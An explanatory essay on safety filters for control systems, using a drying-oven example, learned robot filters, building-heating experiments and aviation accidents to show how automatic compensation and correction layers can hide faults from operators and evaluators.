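A better algorithm cannot make up for the missing information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) that if two states produce the same observation, any filter that works from that observation must treat a given command the same way in both. Their experiments use camera images and no faulty sensors, but the proof covers any observation. A reading of 80 can come from an oven at 80 degrees with a working thermometer or from an oven at 85 degrees with a faulty thermometer. The barrier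 rule permits 80 percent power in both cases, but the correct limit at 85 degrees is 70 percent.

The designer can allow for a known maximum error. If the thermometer may read up to 5 degrees low, setting the filter's limit to 85 keeps the true temperature below 90. But an oven with an accurate thermometer can then never get above 85. Römer and colleagues similarly enlarge the region a person might occupy to allow for measurement error and sensor delay. The allowance fails if a fault makes the error larger than assumed, and detecting such a fault requires another source of information.

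### What the guarantees depend on

The three designs rely on the same basic conditions, but in different ways.

| Condition | Backup switching | Barrier projection | Predictive filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant model | Defines the recoverable region and predicts one step | Shows that the barrier function is valid and predicts the change in margin | Predicts the whole plan |
| State estimate | Places the plant inside or outside the region | Sets the margin | Provides the start of every plan |
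| Actuator authority | The backup command must have its full effect | Some available command must always preserve enough margin | The actuator must be able to carry out every command in the plan |
| Solvable optimisation | Usually not needed during operation | One problem at each step | A larger problem, or a new plan to verify, at each step |
| Timing | The switch must come before the plant leaves the region | The steps must be short enough for the rule | The check must finish before the next command is due |

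Suppose somebody fits a heating element that is 25 percent stronger and does not update the filter. Under sustained demand, the barrier rule now lets the oven settle at 96 degrees. At that temperature the filter sends a command of 48 percent, which would have cooled the oven with the old element. The stronger element produces as much heat at 48 percent as the old one did at 60, enough to hold the oven at 96. This error is visible because the thermometer also reads 96, unlike the error caused by the faulty thermometer. Designers can allow for some model error by predicting a range of outcomes, as Chen and colleagues do. A small error can matter more when the filter predicts further ahead.

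Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. They note that software can often reconstruct missing parts of it from earlier measurements and commands, but that this is error-prone.

Actuator authority means that the actuator can produce the effect the filter relies on. A rover that brakes half as hard on a wet floor needs twice the distance to stop, so a recoverable region calculated for a dry floor includes states from which it will crash. A rate limit placed after the filter can cause a similar problem if the filter does not account for it.

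The optimisation is easy for the oven but can be hard for other systems. Nakamura and colleagues note that the discrete-time barrier problem is in general nonconvex, so finding the best command in time may be difficult. Their filter for a robot arm instead samples thousands of candidates and, among those that pass, picks the one closest to the proposed command. A network that scored each candidate directly took about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 candidates. A method that predicted the outcomes before scoring them took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates, and the computer ran out of memory at 50.

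A continuous-time guarantee also assumes that the filter can react without delay. Suppose a designer sets ω to 2 and runs the filter once a second. At 89 degrees the rule allows the margin to shrink at 2 degrees a second, so it permits 80 percent power, and one second later the oven is at 91, above the limit of 90. Similarly, if a filter checks a simulated plan only at separate moments, the plant could break a limit between them.

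### When no safe command exists

Suppose the heater's power can fall by only 5 points a second. The oven is at 80 degrees, the previous command was 95 and the lowest command now available is 90. The barrier rule allows a command of at most 80, so no available command satisfies it. Even if the power falls as fast as it can, the oven peaks at 90.5 degrees. The filter should have intervened earlier, and would have if its model had included the rate limit.

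Separate rules can also conflict. Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantee to several barrier functions at once, but only if some command satisfies them all.

The actuator needs a command even when the problem has no solution. Chen and colleagues therefore add slack variables, which measure how far a plan breaks each constraint. The filter penalises positive slack heavily instead of forbidding it. In the oven, sending 90 leaves a margin of 7 degrees, but the rule requires 8, so the slack is 1 degree. The filter still produces a command, but it certifies the plan only when every slack is zero. In this example, the slack becomes positive six seconds before the oven passes 90.

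The filter by Nakamura and colleagues switches to a learned safety policy if none of the sampled candidates passes. Römer and colleagues' arm continues with its last checked stop, which remains valid as long as the assumptions behind it hold. A Simplex backup controller can still act outside its recoverable region, but without a guarantee. The designer chooses each of these responses in advance. If the programmer has not planned for a failed calculation, the software might repeat an old command or pass the raw output through unchanged.

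### Filters learned from images

Engineers can write down a temperature limit, but it is much harder to write a formula for when a robot is about to spill an open bag of sweets. Some researchers therefore train the filter on examples. They usually start with a world model, a network that compresses camera images and other measurements into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change after each action.

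Nakamura and colleagues trained such a filter from images labelled as failures or non-failures. One network learns a margin from the labels, positive for safe latents and negative for failures. A second network, which serves as the barrier function, learns by trial and error inside the world model how well the robot can preserve that margin after a given action.

Earlier filters of this kind used an ordinary classifier for the margin. Its score jumps almost directly from "safe" to "failed", so it gives little warning before a failure. Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest single-step jump in the score from an average of 1.2 to 0.17.

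They also changed the barrier network's training data. The network had previously learned mainly from the actions of a cautious safety policy, but in operation it has to evaluate the actions of a policy for completing a task, so they trained it on equal shares of both. Without this mixture, the filter let the arm spill sweets in 20 percent of trials in a test with a deliberately unsafe lift.

### The cost of abrupt switching

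Nakamura and colleagues also used the bag of sweets to compare projection with switching to the safety policy. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions, chosen to produce different behaviour. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62 percent of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38 percent. Switching prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62 percent of trials, so its success rate was still 38 percent. Projection also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80 percent. Without the smoothing penalty, projection did no better than switching.

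Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid abrupt switches by blending two commands:

executed = (1 − λ) × raw + λ × backup

λ = (e^(p × (1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge, and p sets how late the backup controller begins to dominate. If a monitor predicts an imminent violation, λ becomes 1 and the backup takes over completely. For the oven, if m falls from 1 at 70 degrees to 0 at 90 and p is 2, then λ is 0.27 at 80 degrees. Blending a 95 percent command with a backup command of zero then gives about 69 percent, whereas the barrier rule would have allowed 80 percent. Blending is smooth, but it alters commands that needed no correction.

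Cao and colleagues compared blending with switching in four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. On a quadrotor, blending averaged a score of 741 with no safety violations, while switching averaged 18 with 50 violations. On a cart balancing a pole, blending scored 478 and switching scored 385, both with no violations. Switching scored slightly better at controlling blood glucose, and on a four-legged robot the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The controllers were learning while the filters acted, so the scores also include the filters' effect on training.

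Even a smooth correction can cause a task to fail if it pushes the machine into situations that the learned controller's training didn't cover. In a block-sorting task beside a person, the arm built by Römer and colleagues succeeded in 80 percent of trials when the filter slowed or stopped it along its intended path, but in 43 percent with a barrier-function filter, which steered it away from the person. The detours often led to positions absent from the training data, and the controller had difficulty recovering. Nakamura and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. From one of the three starting positions, their projection filter sometimes pushed the arm into unfamiliar situations, and the arm stalled in 60 percent of trials.

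### How cautious are learned filters?

Mootz and colleagues measured how often learned filters refuse safe actions. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block is visible in the camera image but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes if it refuses them.

They compared three filters. One used the world model's own latent, one used a world model also trained on safety labels, and one had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. To make the comparison fair, they gave all three the same target of accepting at most 2 percent of unsafe actions. They set the threshold by conformal calibration. In this method, the filter gives a danger score to each of 598 unsafe actions that it has not trained on. The threshold is the 11th lowest score, and the filter refuses every action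 that scores at least that much. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2 percent chance of being accepted.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model's own latent | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of the goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, the last two figures fell to 6 and 1 percent. In the maze runs, that filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19 percent of safe actions. The results come from one simulated environment and describe particular classifiers rather than the best possible ones.

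Much of the over-caution arises because the latent leaves out the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it could refuse the unsafe action only by refusing the safe one too. The filter on the separate encoder was correct for both scenes in 86 percent of pairs.

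### Which guarantees survive learning?

Whether the safety guarantee holds depends on which part of the filter is learned. Zhao and colleagues learn only the strictness of the filter's barrier rule, which they train together with the controller. In the oven, a network would set ω at each temperature. Whatever the value of ω, the term ω × h is zero at 90 degrees, so the rule permits at most 60 percent power there and the temperature cannot rise further. In continuous time, the full guarantee holds as long as the barrier function is valid and some command always satisfies the constraints.

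Chen and colleagues allow the plant model to be a neural network. Their method calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's predictions and treats any remaining mismatch with the real plant as a disturbance. The filter guarantees safety over the planned steps only if the mismatch stays within the assumed range and every slack is zero.

A safety filter has no formal guarantee of safety when the latent, its dynamics and the barrier function are all learned. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this about their filter, and the evidence for the filter is its record in trials.

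Conformal calibration instead offers a statistical bound that holds even for a poor classifier. But the designer must fix the encoder and classifier before calibrating, and the unsafe actions met in use must resemble those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left a planner's actions for future work. A camera fault after calibration would also break the match. The bound covers the whole system only if the backup keeps the plant recoverable after every refusal.

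Even when these conditions hold, the bound applies to each unsafe action, not to a whole mission. If a filter has a 2 percent chance of accepting each unsafe action, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is about 64 percent. The bound is also an average over all kinds of hazard. The filter on the world model's own latent accepted 1.8 percent of unsafe actions overall, within its target, but 15 percent of those that were unsafe because of the block.

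## How does compensation hide a fault?

A control system can hide a fault by keeping the machine working in any of three ways. Feedback can cancel the symptom, redundant parts can do the work of a failed one, and a correction layer can change an abnormal command into a normal one. Each leaves evidence of the fault in a different place.

If part of the heating element burns out in the oven set to 200 degrees, the controller raises the power until the temperature recovers. The thermometer then reads 200 degrees as usual, but the oven is using more power than before.

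The same oven could instead have a working element and three thermometers, one of which breaks and reads 340 degrees. The software uses the median of the three readings, so the oven stays at 200 degrees and the power stays at 60 percent. The only sign of the fault is the 340 reading that the software ignored. The oven is also no longer protected against a second bad thermometer.

With a correction layer, the sign of a fault is in the raw output. When a clamp cuts a faulty output of 140 percent to 100, the heater gets the same command it normally gets during warm-up, so someone who sees only the executed command cannot tell the fault from a normal warm-up.

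Feedback and redundancy have both hidden faults in aircraft, as documented in the three cases below by the people involved or by accident investigators. The autopilots and sensor software in these cases were conventional rather than learned, so the cases show how masking works, but they are not evidence of how common it is with neural networks.

### A heater that slowly wears out

Because the oven's temperature holds steady only when p × u = 60, any controller that holds the temperature must send

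u = 60 / p

whether it is a neural network or a single line of code. The table assumes the version of the heater rule that also accumulates past errors, which brings the oven back to 200 degrees as long as the heater has power to spare.

| Heater effectiveness p | Steady power u | Oven temperature | Fastest possible warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 60% | 200 | 4 degrees a second |
| 0.9 | 66.7% | 200 | 3 degrees a second |
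| 0.8 | 75% | 200 | 2 degrees a second |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 200 | 1 degree a second |
| 0.6 | 100% | 200 | None |
| 0.5 | 100% (120% needed) | Falling by 1 degree a second | None |

The heater can lose 40 percent of its effectiveness without any lasting change in temperature, but the loss reduces the oven's reserve of heating power. Suppose somebody leaves the door ajar, and the oven loses 10 more units of heat each second. A healthy heater can hold the temperature at 70 percent power. At p = 0.65 the heater would need 108 percent, so the oven cools by half a degree a second even at full power, and the operator will probably blame the door.

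How much of the fault shows in the temperature depends on how fast the fault develops. If p drops suddenly from 1 to 0.8, the oven cools by about 3.3 degrees before it starts to recover, and it is within 0.2 degrees of the target two minutes later. An attentive operator might notice that dip. With gradual wear there is almost nothing to notice. The accumulated term has to rise as fast as u does, and each degree of shortfall raises it by 0.1 points a second, so

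shortfall = (rise in u per second) / 0.1

If the heater declines evenly from 1 to 0.6 over 400 days, the shortfall never exceeds 0.00002 degrees.

The command reveals the fault, because p = 60 / u, but only to someone who knows what the command should be. A draughty room also raises u, so a high command doesn't necessarily mean the heater is faulty. The fault is hardest to notice early, because losing the first tenth of the heater's effectiveness raises the command by only 6.7 percentage points, while losing the fourth tenth raises it by 14.3. Once p falls below 0.6, the executed command stays at 100 percent. The raw output keeps rising as the oven cools, but the clamp cuts it back to 100 percent. Feedback can no longer hide the fault at this stage, but the clamp, which is a correction layer, keeps its further growth from showing in the executed command.

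### Bainbridge on camouflage

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes. The trend then becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. In the oven, the temperature begins to fall only when the heater reaches full power.

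The operator then has to take over unprepared. People who control a plant by hand build up a picture of its current state, and Bainbridge notes that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. Someone who has only been supervising the automatic controls has no such picture and may have lost some manual skill. Watching more closely helps little. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

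She concluded that designers should make the automatic equipment itself monitor unusual movement of variables, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". For the oven, the first recommendation could mean an alarm when the steady power passes 80 percent. That happens at p = 0.75, while the heater can still warm the oven by 1.5 degrees a second.

The second conclusion conflicts with graceful degradation, a quality that engineers often admire. A system that degrades gracefully gets worse little by little instead of stopping. Bainbridge acknowledges that lists comparing people with computers count this as a human advantage, but she advises against copying it in computers because a gradual failure is harder to notice. The oven controller degrades in this way.

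### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine stopped responding. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

The aircraft had met turbulence, and an automatic system had reduced the power of all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the fourth did not accelerate properly and went out about a minute and a half later. Thrust was greater on the left than on the right, so the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot resisted by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could not control the rudder, and it could turn the wheel at most about 22.9 degrees.

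| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Close to the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank angle corresponds to the oven's temperature, and the wheel's deflection to the heater's power. Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the wheel went from a slight deflection to its limit, while the bank angle changed by about a degree. The aircraft was also slowing down, so the wheel had to turn further.

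The captain was watching the airspeed. He tried to lower the nose through the autopilot. When that did not work quickly enough, he disconnected it at 10:14:50. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The crew believed their attitude indicators had failed, but the investigators found that the instruments were working and the crew were probably disoriented. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and he levelled off at about 9,500. The dive had broken off large parts of the horizontal tail. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the aircraft landed in San Francisco.

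The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Only the airspeed and the position of the control wheel showed how the situation was worsening, and pilots did not normally include the wheel in their instrument scan. The investigators thought the captain would probably have noticed how much correction the aircraft needed if he had been flying by hand.

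The autopilot hid how little control it had left, but only for a while. It did not hide the engine failure, which the flight engineer had reported, and the crew were trying to restart the engine. The aircraft was banking to the right from 10:13:58, and the captain's attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator, showed this for 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. His training had covered engine failures, and his manual recommended using the rudder. The NTSB concluded that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on.

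The investigators also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taiwan, but decided that the evidence pointed to distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot.

### Norman and the silent autopilot

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted the usual criticisms of automation, citing Bainbridge among others. But he argued that the harm comes from giving the people in charge too little feedback about what the automation is doing, not from letting it take over a task.

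One of his examples is a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA's voluntary reporting system in 1987. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet, and the second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 when he noticed that the level in tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing through a window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was off-centre to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other.

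The autopilot had been correcting the imbalance by turning the wheel, as it did on the China Airlines flight. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but nobody remarked on it until the second officer raised the fuel discrepancy. The autopilot hid the imbalance by keeping the wings level, but it didn't control the fuel gauge reading, which revealed the leak. Feedback can hide a fault only in the variables it regulates, and a fault often affects other variables too.

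Norman took part in an informal repeat of the leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer did not notice the wheel, even though he had read the original report. One trial with one crew proves little, but it suggests that putting information in the cockpit does not ensure that anyone uses it.

Norman then asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. If an engine weakens or fuel leaks, the autopilot compensates without alerting the crew, who find out by chance or when it can no longer compensate. With the first officer flying, the captain is just as far removed from the controls, but the first officer would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." That remark can start a search for the cause before either pilot knows what it is.

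Norman describes the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod to show that silence is dangerous even without automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer told him they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied. He was also the president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other pilot needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

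These examples support Norman's claim that people need feedback from the person or system in control, but they also weaken the comparison between the autopilot and the first officer, because a first officer may stay silent, speak too late, or get no response. On the China Airlines flight, the first officer told the captain that the aircraft was banking right at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

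Norman's account of that flight also differs from the NTSB's. He writes that the crew were unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit. According to the NTSB, they knew the engine had lost thrust, and more than three minutes passed between that and the loss of control. An autopilot that reported its growing correction might still have helped, because the crew did not know it was close to its limit. But the fuel leak is better evidence for Norman's argument, because there the compensation hid the fault itself.

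Norman says designers leave this feedback out because the equipment works without it, and they consider the job finished when the equipment does what the customer asked for. He thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive wheel correction. In 1989, he saw the difficulty as building one that would also detect the next problem, in a different system, and report it without irritating the crew. Alarms with a single threshold were already so numerous and unreliable that they caused problems themselves.

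Norman's position is closer to Bainbridge's than the title of his paper suggests. Both wanted the automatic equipment to monitor for unusual behaviour. Bainbridge was more concerned with people recognising a failure when it happened, while Norman wanted them to get continuous updates before then. For the oven, this might mean a display showing that holding the same temperature now takes 75 percent power, up from 60.

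### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth to Kuala Lumpur when, at about 36,500 feet, its flight computers began to receive false acceleration data. The nose rose to about 18 degrees, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The displays showed that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew landed safely back in Perth. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the false data to an accelerometer that had failed in June 2001.

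The accelerometer was one of six in a unit that also contained six gyroscopes and four processors. The unit could keep working with a failed part in any of these groups, so airlines could postpone maintenance rather than disrupt their schedules. When accelerometer 5 failed, the software stopped using it and the unit's outputs remained correct. Most accelerometers of this type output zero when they fail, but this one output high values.

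The aircraft recorded a maintenance message that technicians could read on the ground, but displayed nothing to the crew. A second failure in the same group would have produced a status message in the cockpit, and the airline would then have had three days to replace the unit. There was no deadline after a first failure. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines decided whether to remove a unit that had triggered only the maintenance message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

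The message also gave little information. The aircraft had recorded the same message in June 1998, and the unit passed its check afterwards. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither failure would have produced a new message, because the existing one already reported an internal failure. The same message therefore covered the failed accelerometer, processor and gyroscope. Technicians loaded new software into the unit in January 2003 and again in January 2005, but the failed accelerometer remained inside.

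Because of a software error, the unit stopped registering accelerometer 5 as failed every time the aircraft's electrical system restarted. The maintenance computer still had a record of the failure, but the unit did not check it on startup. The error had no effect until accelerometer 6 failed, about a second before the upset. The software correctly stopped using number 6, but then began using number 5 again and labelled the resulting data as valid. The unit's navigation outputs, which also depended on the accelerometers, stayed correct, so the fault affected only the values it sent to the flight controls.

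Other software had hidden this error too. Every version contained it, but some functions in version 3 suppressed its effect. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error. The tests before certification never included the sequence needed to trigger it, in which one accelerometer fails with a high value, the power restarts and a second accelerometer fails. The weakness on Qantas Flight 72 also depended on an untested sequence.

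Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, use the ATSB's report to show how the design hid information from two groups, the first of which was the maintenance staff. The unit still met its requirements with a failed part, so no rule required them to replace it, and the unit gradually lost its redundancy while the aircraft appeared healthy.

The second group was the flight crew. Other Boeing types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 did not, because its redundant systems were supposed to reject bad data automatically. The crew faced contradictory readings without knowing which to trust. The captain also pressed the disconnect switches for the autothrottle, which controls engine power, but left it armed, so it later reactivated in response to false indications of low speed. Johnson and Holloway argue that this uncertainty made it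 harder for the crew to understand what was happening.

Johnson and Holloway go further and write that masking a first failure implies that training and documents will not cover the second. That is a real risk but not an inevitable one, because a manufacturer can keep a minor fault off the cockpit displays and still tell pilots what to do if the readings become unreliable. Boeing added such a checklist in December 2006. The ATSB's main findings are also narrower than Johnson and Holloway's analysis. In them, the ATSB names the software error as the only contributing safety factor and does not criticise the airline for continuing to fly with the failed accelerometer.

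### Is masking to blame, or masking without repair?

An engineer could reply that fault tolerance is meant to mask errors, so that a failed part doesn't affect the system's output. Johnson and Holloway list the benefits: critical services continue, crews have fewer checklists to work through, and maintenance staff can deal with urgent problems first instead of rushing unscheduled repairs. They say they do not want to discourage the use of redundancy.

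Flight 124 mostly supports this reply. Without masking, the high values from accelerometer 5 could have reached the flight controls in June 2001. Another form of masking made the first pitching movement in 2005 less severe. The flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from an independent backup and selected a middle value. Engineers had concluded during development that this function was unnecessary, but Boeing kept it. But the failed accelerometer stayed in the aircraft for 1,510 days, and replacing the unit at any time in that period would have removed one of the conditions that the ATSB considered necessary for the upset.

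The software error is harder to excuse in this way, because the software that excluded failed parts was itself part of the masking. Later versions allowed a part to return to use if its fault appeared to have been temporary. That can save an airline from replacing a good unit, but it can also bring back a bad part. A unit that permanently disconnected any failed accelerometer could not have brought back a bad one, though it would have discarded some good ones. Masking therefore adds risk even when repairs are prompt, because its mechanisms can have faults of their own.

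"Masking without repair" also describes the other two cases poorly, since a crew cannot mend a fuel tank in flight and could not restart the 747's engine at 41,000 feet. The crews could still have acted on what the autopilot was doing. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots who lost an engine were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and to disconnect and re-engage the autopilot as part of the procedure. The rudder would then have taken over the steady part of the correction, and the autopilot would have regained most of its range. On the China Airlines flight, the captain never used the rudder before he lost control.

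Without the autopilot's compensation, the aircraft would have begun to roll sooner, while it was flying faster and the crew had more time. In that limited sense, the masking made things worse. But an autopilot that disconnects as soon as an engine fails gives the crew another task when they are already busy. Limiting the compensation, or alerting the crew to it, would have kept the autopilot's help and given the captain a reason to look at the control wheel.

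Accident reports are also a biased source for judging masking, because nobody publishes one when a redundant part fails, the aircraft lands normally, and a technician replaces the part the next day. The three cases can show that hidden compensation is dangerous under certain conditions, but not whether masking causes more accidents than it prevents. How long a hidden fault can safely remain in place depends on the machine.

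The response to Flight 124 combined masking with disclosure and repair. The airline told its 777 pilots to check for failed accelerometers before departure, so they now looked for a fault that had previously concerned only technicians. On 29 August 2005, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to install version 3 of the software, which still contained the error but suppressed its effect. In November, Boeing directed airlines to a new version that removed the error.

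## Can a safety filter make a poor controller look competent?

Yes. Suppose the drying oven's controller has learned nothing and outputs 95 percent whatever the thermometer reads. Parts spoil above 90 degrees, but the barrier filter still keeps the temperature just below that. The parts dry about as fast as the limit allows, and none spoil.

A good controller that holds the oven at 88 degrees would also spoil no parts, but would dry them slightly more slowly. If engineers count only the violations that remain after filtering, both controllers get a perfect score, because the count measures the controller and the filter together. The filter can therefore hide the model's fault during testing, before the oven goes into use.

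### Measuring the controller separately from the filter

Four measurements help to separate the two:

- The violation before filtering is how far the raw output would take the plant past its limit in the next step, according to a model of the plant.
- The violation after filtering is the same figure for the executed command.
- The size of the correction is the distance between the raw output and the executed command.
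- A filter-off test runs the controller in simulation with a protective layer switched off.

In the notation of the barrier filter, where h is the margin and f predicts the next state, the first three are

V_pre = max(0, −h(f(x, u_des)))

V_post = max(0, −h(f(x, u_act)))

c = ‖u_act − u_des‖

For the oven controller that always outputs 95 percent, with α at 0.8 as before, they have these values:

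| Oven temperature | Executed command | Violation before filtering | Violation after filtering | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 15 points |
| 88 | 64% | 1.5 degrees | 0 | 31 points |
| 89 | 62% | 2.5 degrees | 0 | 33 points |
| 90 | 60% | 3.5 degrees | 0 | 35 points |

At 80 degrees, the filter corrects an output that would not have broken the limit on the next step, so the size of the correction may not match the violation before filtering.

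The violation before filtering can also understate how bad a controller is. It covers a single step from a state that the filter has kept safe, so for this controller it never exceeds 3.5 degrees. With the filter off, the errors add up, and an oven that starts at 80 degrees passes 90 in the third second and reaches 150 after 20 seconds. Engineers therefore run the filter-off test in simulation.

That test can also be too harsh on a controller that trained with a filter, because the controller may never have encountered the states it reaches without one. If it fails in those states, it depends on the filter, but the two together may still be safe.

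### Wang's test on simulated buildings

*Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint from June 2026, applied these measurements to controllers for heating buildings. Much of the paper concerns a controller that contains a small quantum circuit, but that is incidental here because the circuit has only 12 of the controller's roughly 400 trainable parameters, and the measurements work for any controller.

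Wang used two buildings from BOPTEST, a public set of building simulators. Each episode covered one day in 15-minute steps. Two heating periods, three electricity-price profiles and five random seeds gave 60 episodes per method across the two buildings.

Every raw output passed through two correction layers. The first, a barrier filter, was designed to keep the rooms within a comfortable temperature range, but its slack variables allowed some violation. The second, the runtime guard, kept commands within the range found in logged safe operation and excluded combinations of actuator settings that make no physical sense. Wang measured each layer's corrections separately.

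The seven controllers were a rule-based one and two versions each of a large network, a small network and the quantum policy. The first version of each learned policy copied logged commands. The second also had an intervention budget, a limit on how much the barrier filter should have to correct during training.

| Controller | Violation before correction | Violation after correction | Correction by barrier filter | Correction by runtime guard |
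| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0 |
| Large network, copying | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 |
| Large network, with budget | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 |
| Small network, copying | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.340 |
| Small network, with budget | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| Quantum policy, copying | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.189 |
| Quantum policy, with budget | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.138 | 0.123 |

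The rule-based controller is a clear case of masking. Before correction, its violation was about 14 times that of the worst learned policy. After correction, it ranked fourth of the seven controllers, slightly ahead of both quantum policies, so someone who saw only the corrected violations would have no reason to single it out.

Measuring the layers separately also prevents a mistake about the learned policies. The runtime guard made 85 percent of the correction for the large network that copied logged commands. A researcher who logged only the total correction could greatly reduce it by training the network to stay inside the guard's range, then wrongly conclude that the network had learned to keep the temperature safe.

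### Does Wang's table support the claim?

Wang presents the experiment as evidence that filters can silently repair incompetent learned policies. The rule-based controller fits that description, except that it isn't learned. By Wang's own measure, all six learned policies had a higher violation after the two layers together corrected their commands than before, so the layers can't have been hiding temperature violations by these policies.

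Wang does not explain the increase or report the violation between the two layers. The runtime guard is the more likely cause, because it is designed to keep commands familiar and physically sensible, not to keep the temperature in range. The only controller that improved was the rule-based one, which was also the only one whose commands the guard did not change.

The table also contradicts its caption's claim that, among the learned policies, the quantum policy with a budget relied least on the safety layers. Its total correction was 0.261, higher than the 0.229 and 0.259 for the large and small networks with a budget.

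Wang then switched off the runtime guard but left the barrier filter on, so this test could not show whether a policy was safe by itself, although Wang describes it as isolating the policy's own safety. The test did expose a serious failure in the large network with a budget, which had the lowest violation before correction and the lowest total correction of all seven controllers. Without the guard, its combinations of actuator settings were so strange that its energy use rose from 586 kilowatt-hours to 2.6 million. Over a one-day episode, that is an average of more than 100 megawatts, which no such building could draw.

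Wang traces this failure to part of the training. The network learned to minimise the energy use that another network predicted, and it found commands for which the prediction was badly wrong. The one-step measurements did not reveal this problem, which appeared only in the guard-off test. So the guard did hide a weakness in the learned policy, but the weakness was in the policy's choice of actuator settings.

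In a third building, all the methods produced identical trajectories under the guard's limits, so tests there could not show whether a controller was good or bad. Wang left that building out of the main results.

### Why a filter can stop a controller from learning

A filter that is active during training can also help produce a poor controller. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries commands, receives a reward for the result and shifts towards commands that bring higher rewards. Many methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict the future reward of each command. Training then moves the controller's output in the direction that raises this prediction.

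Suppose the oven is at 80 degrees, where the filter allows a command of at most 80 percent, and the best command for the task is 70 percent. The filter changes raw outputs of 85, 95 and 100 percent to 80. All three lead to the same temperature and earn the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. A controller that outputs 95 percent therefore gets no signal that a lower output would be better.

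Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of including a filter in training. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner proposes a command and observes only the outcome. The other treats the filter as the controller's last layer and differentiates through it, which means calculating how a small change in the raw output would change the executed command.

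Both methods lose information. In the first, the critic's prediction is the same for every raw output beyond the filter's limit. In the second, a small change to the raw output has no calculated effect, because the filter turns both 95 and 94 into 80. If a command has several parts, such as forces in different directions, training loses information only about changes directly toward or away from the limit, and can still improve the command along the limit.

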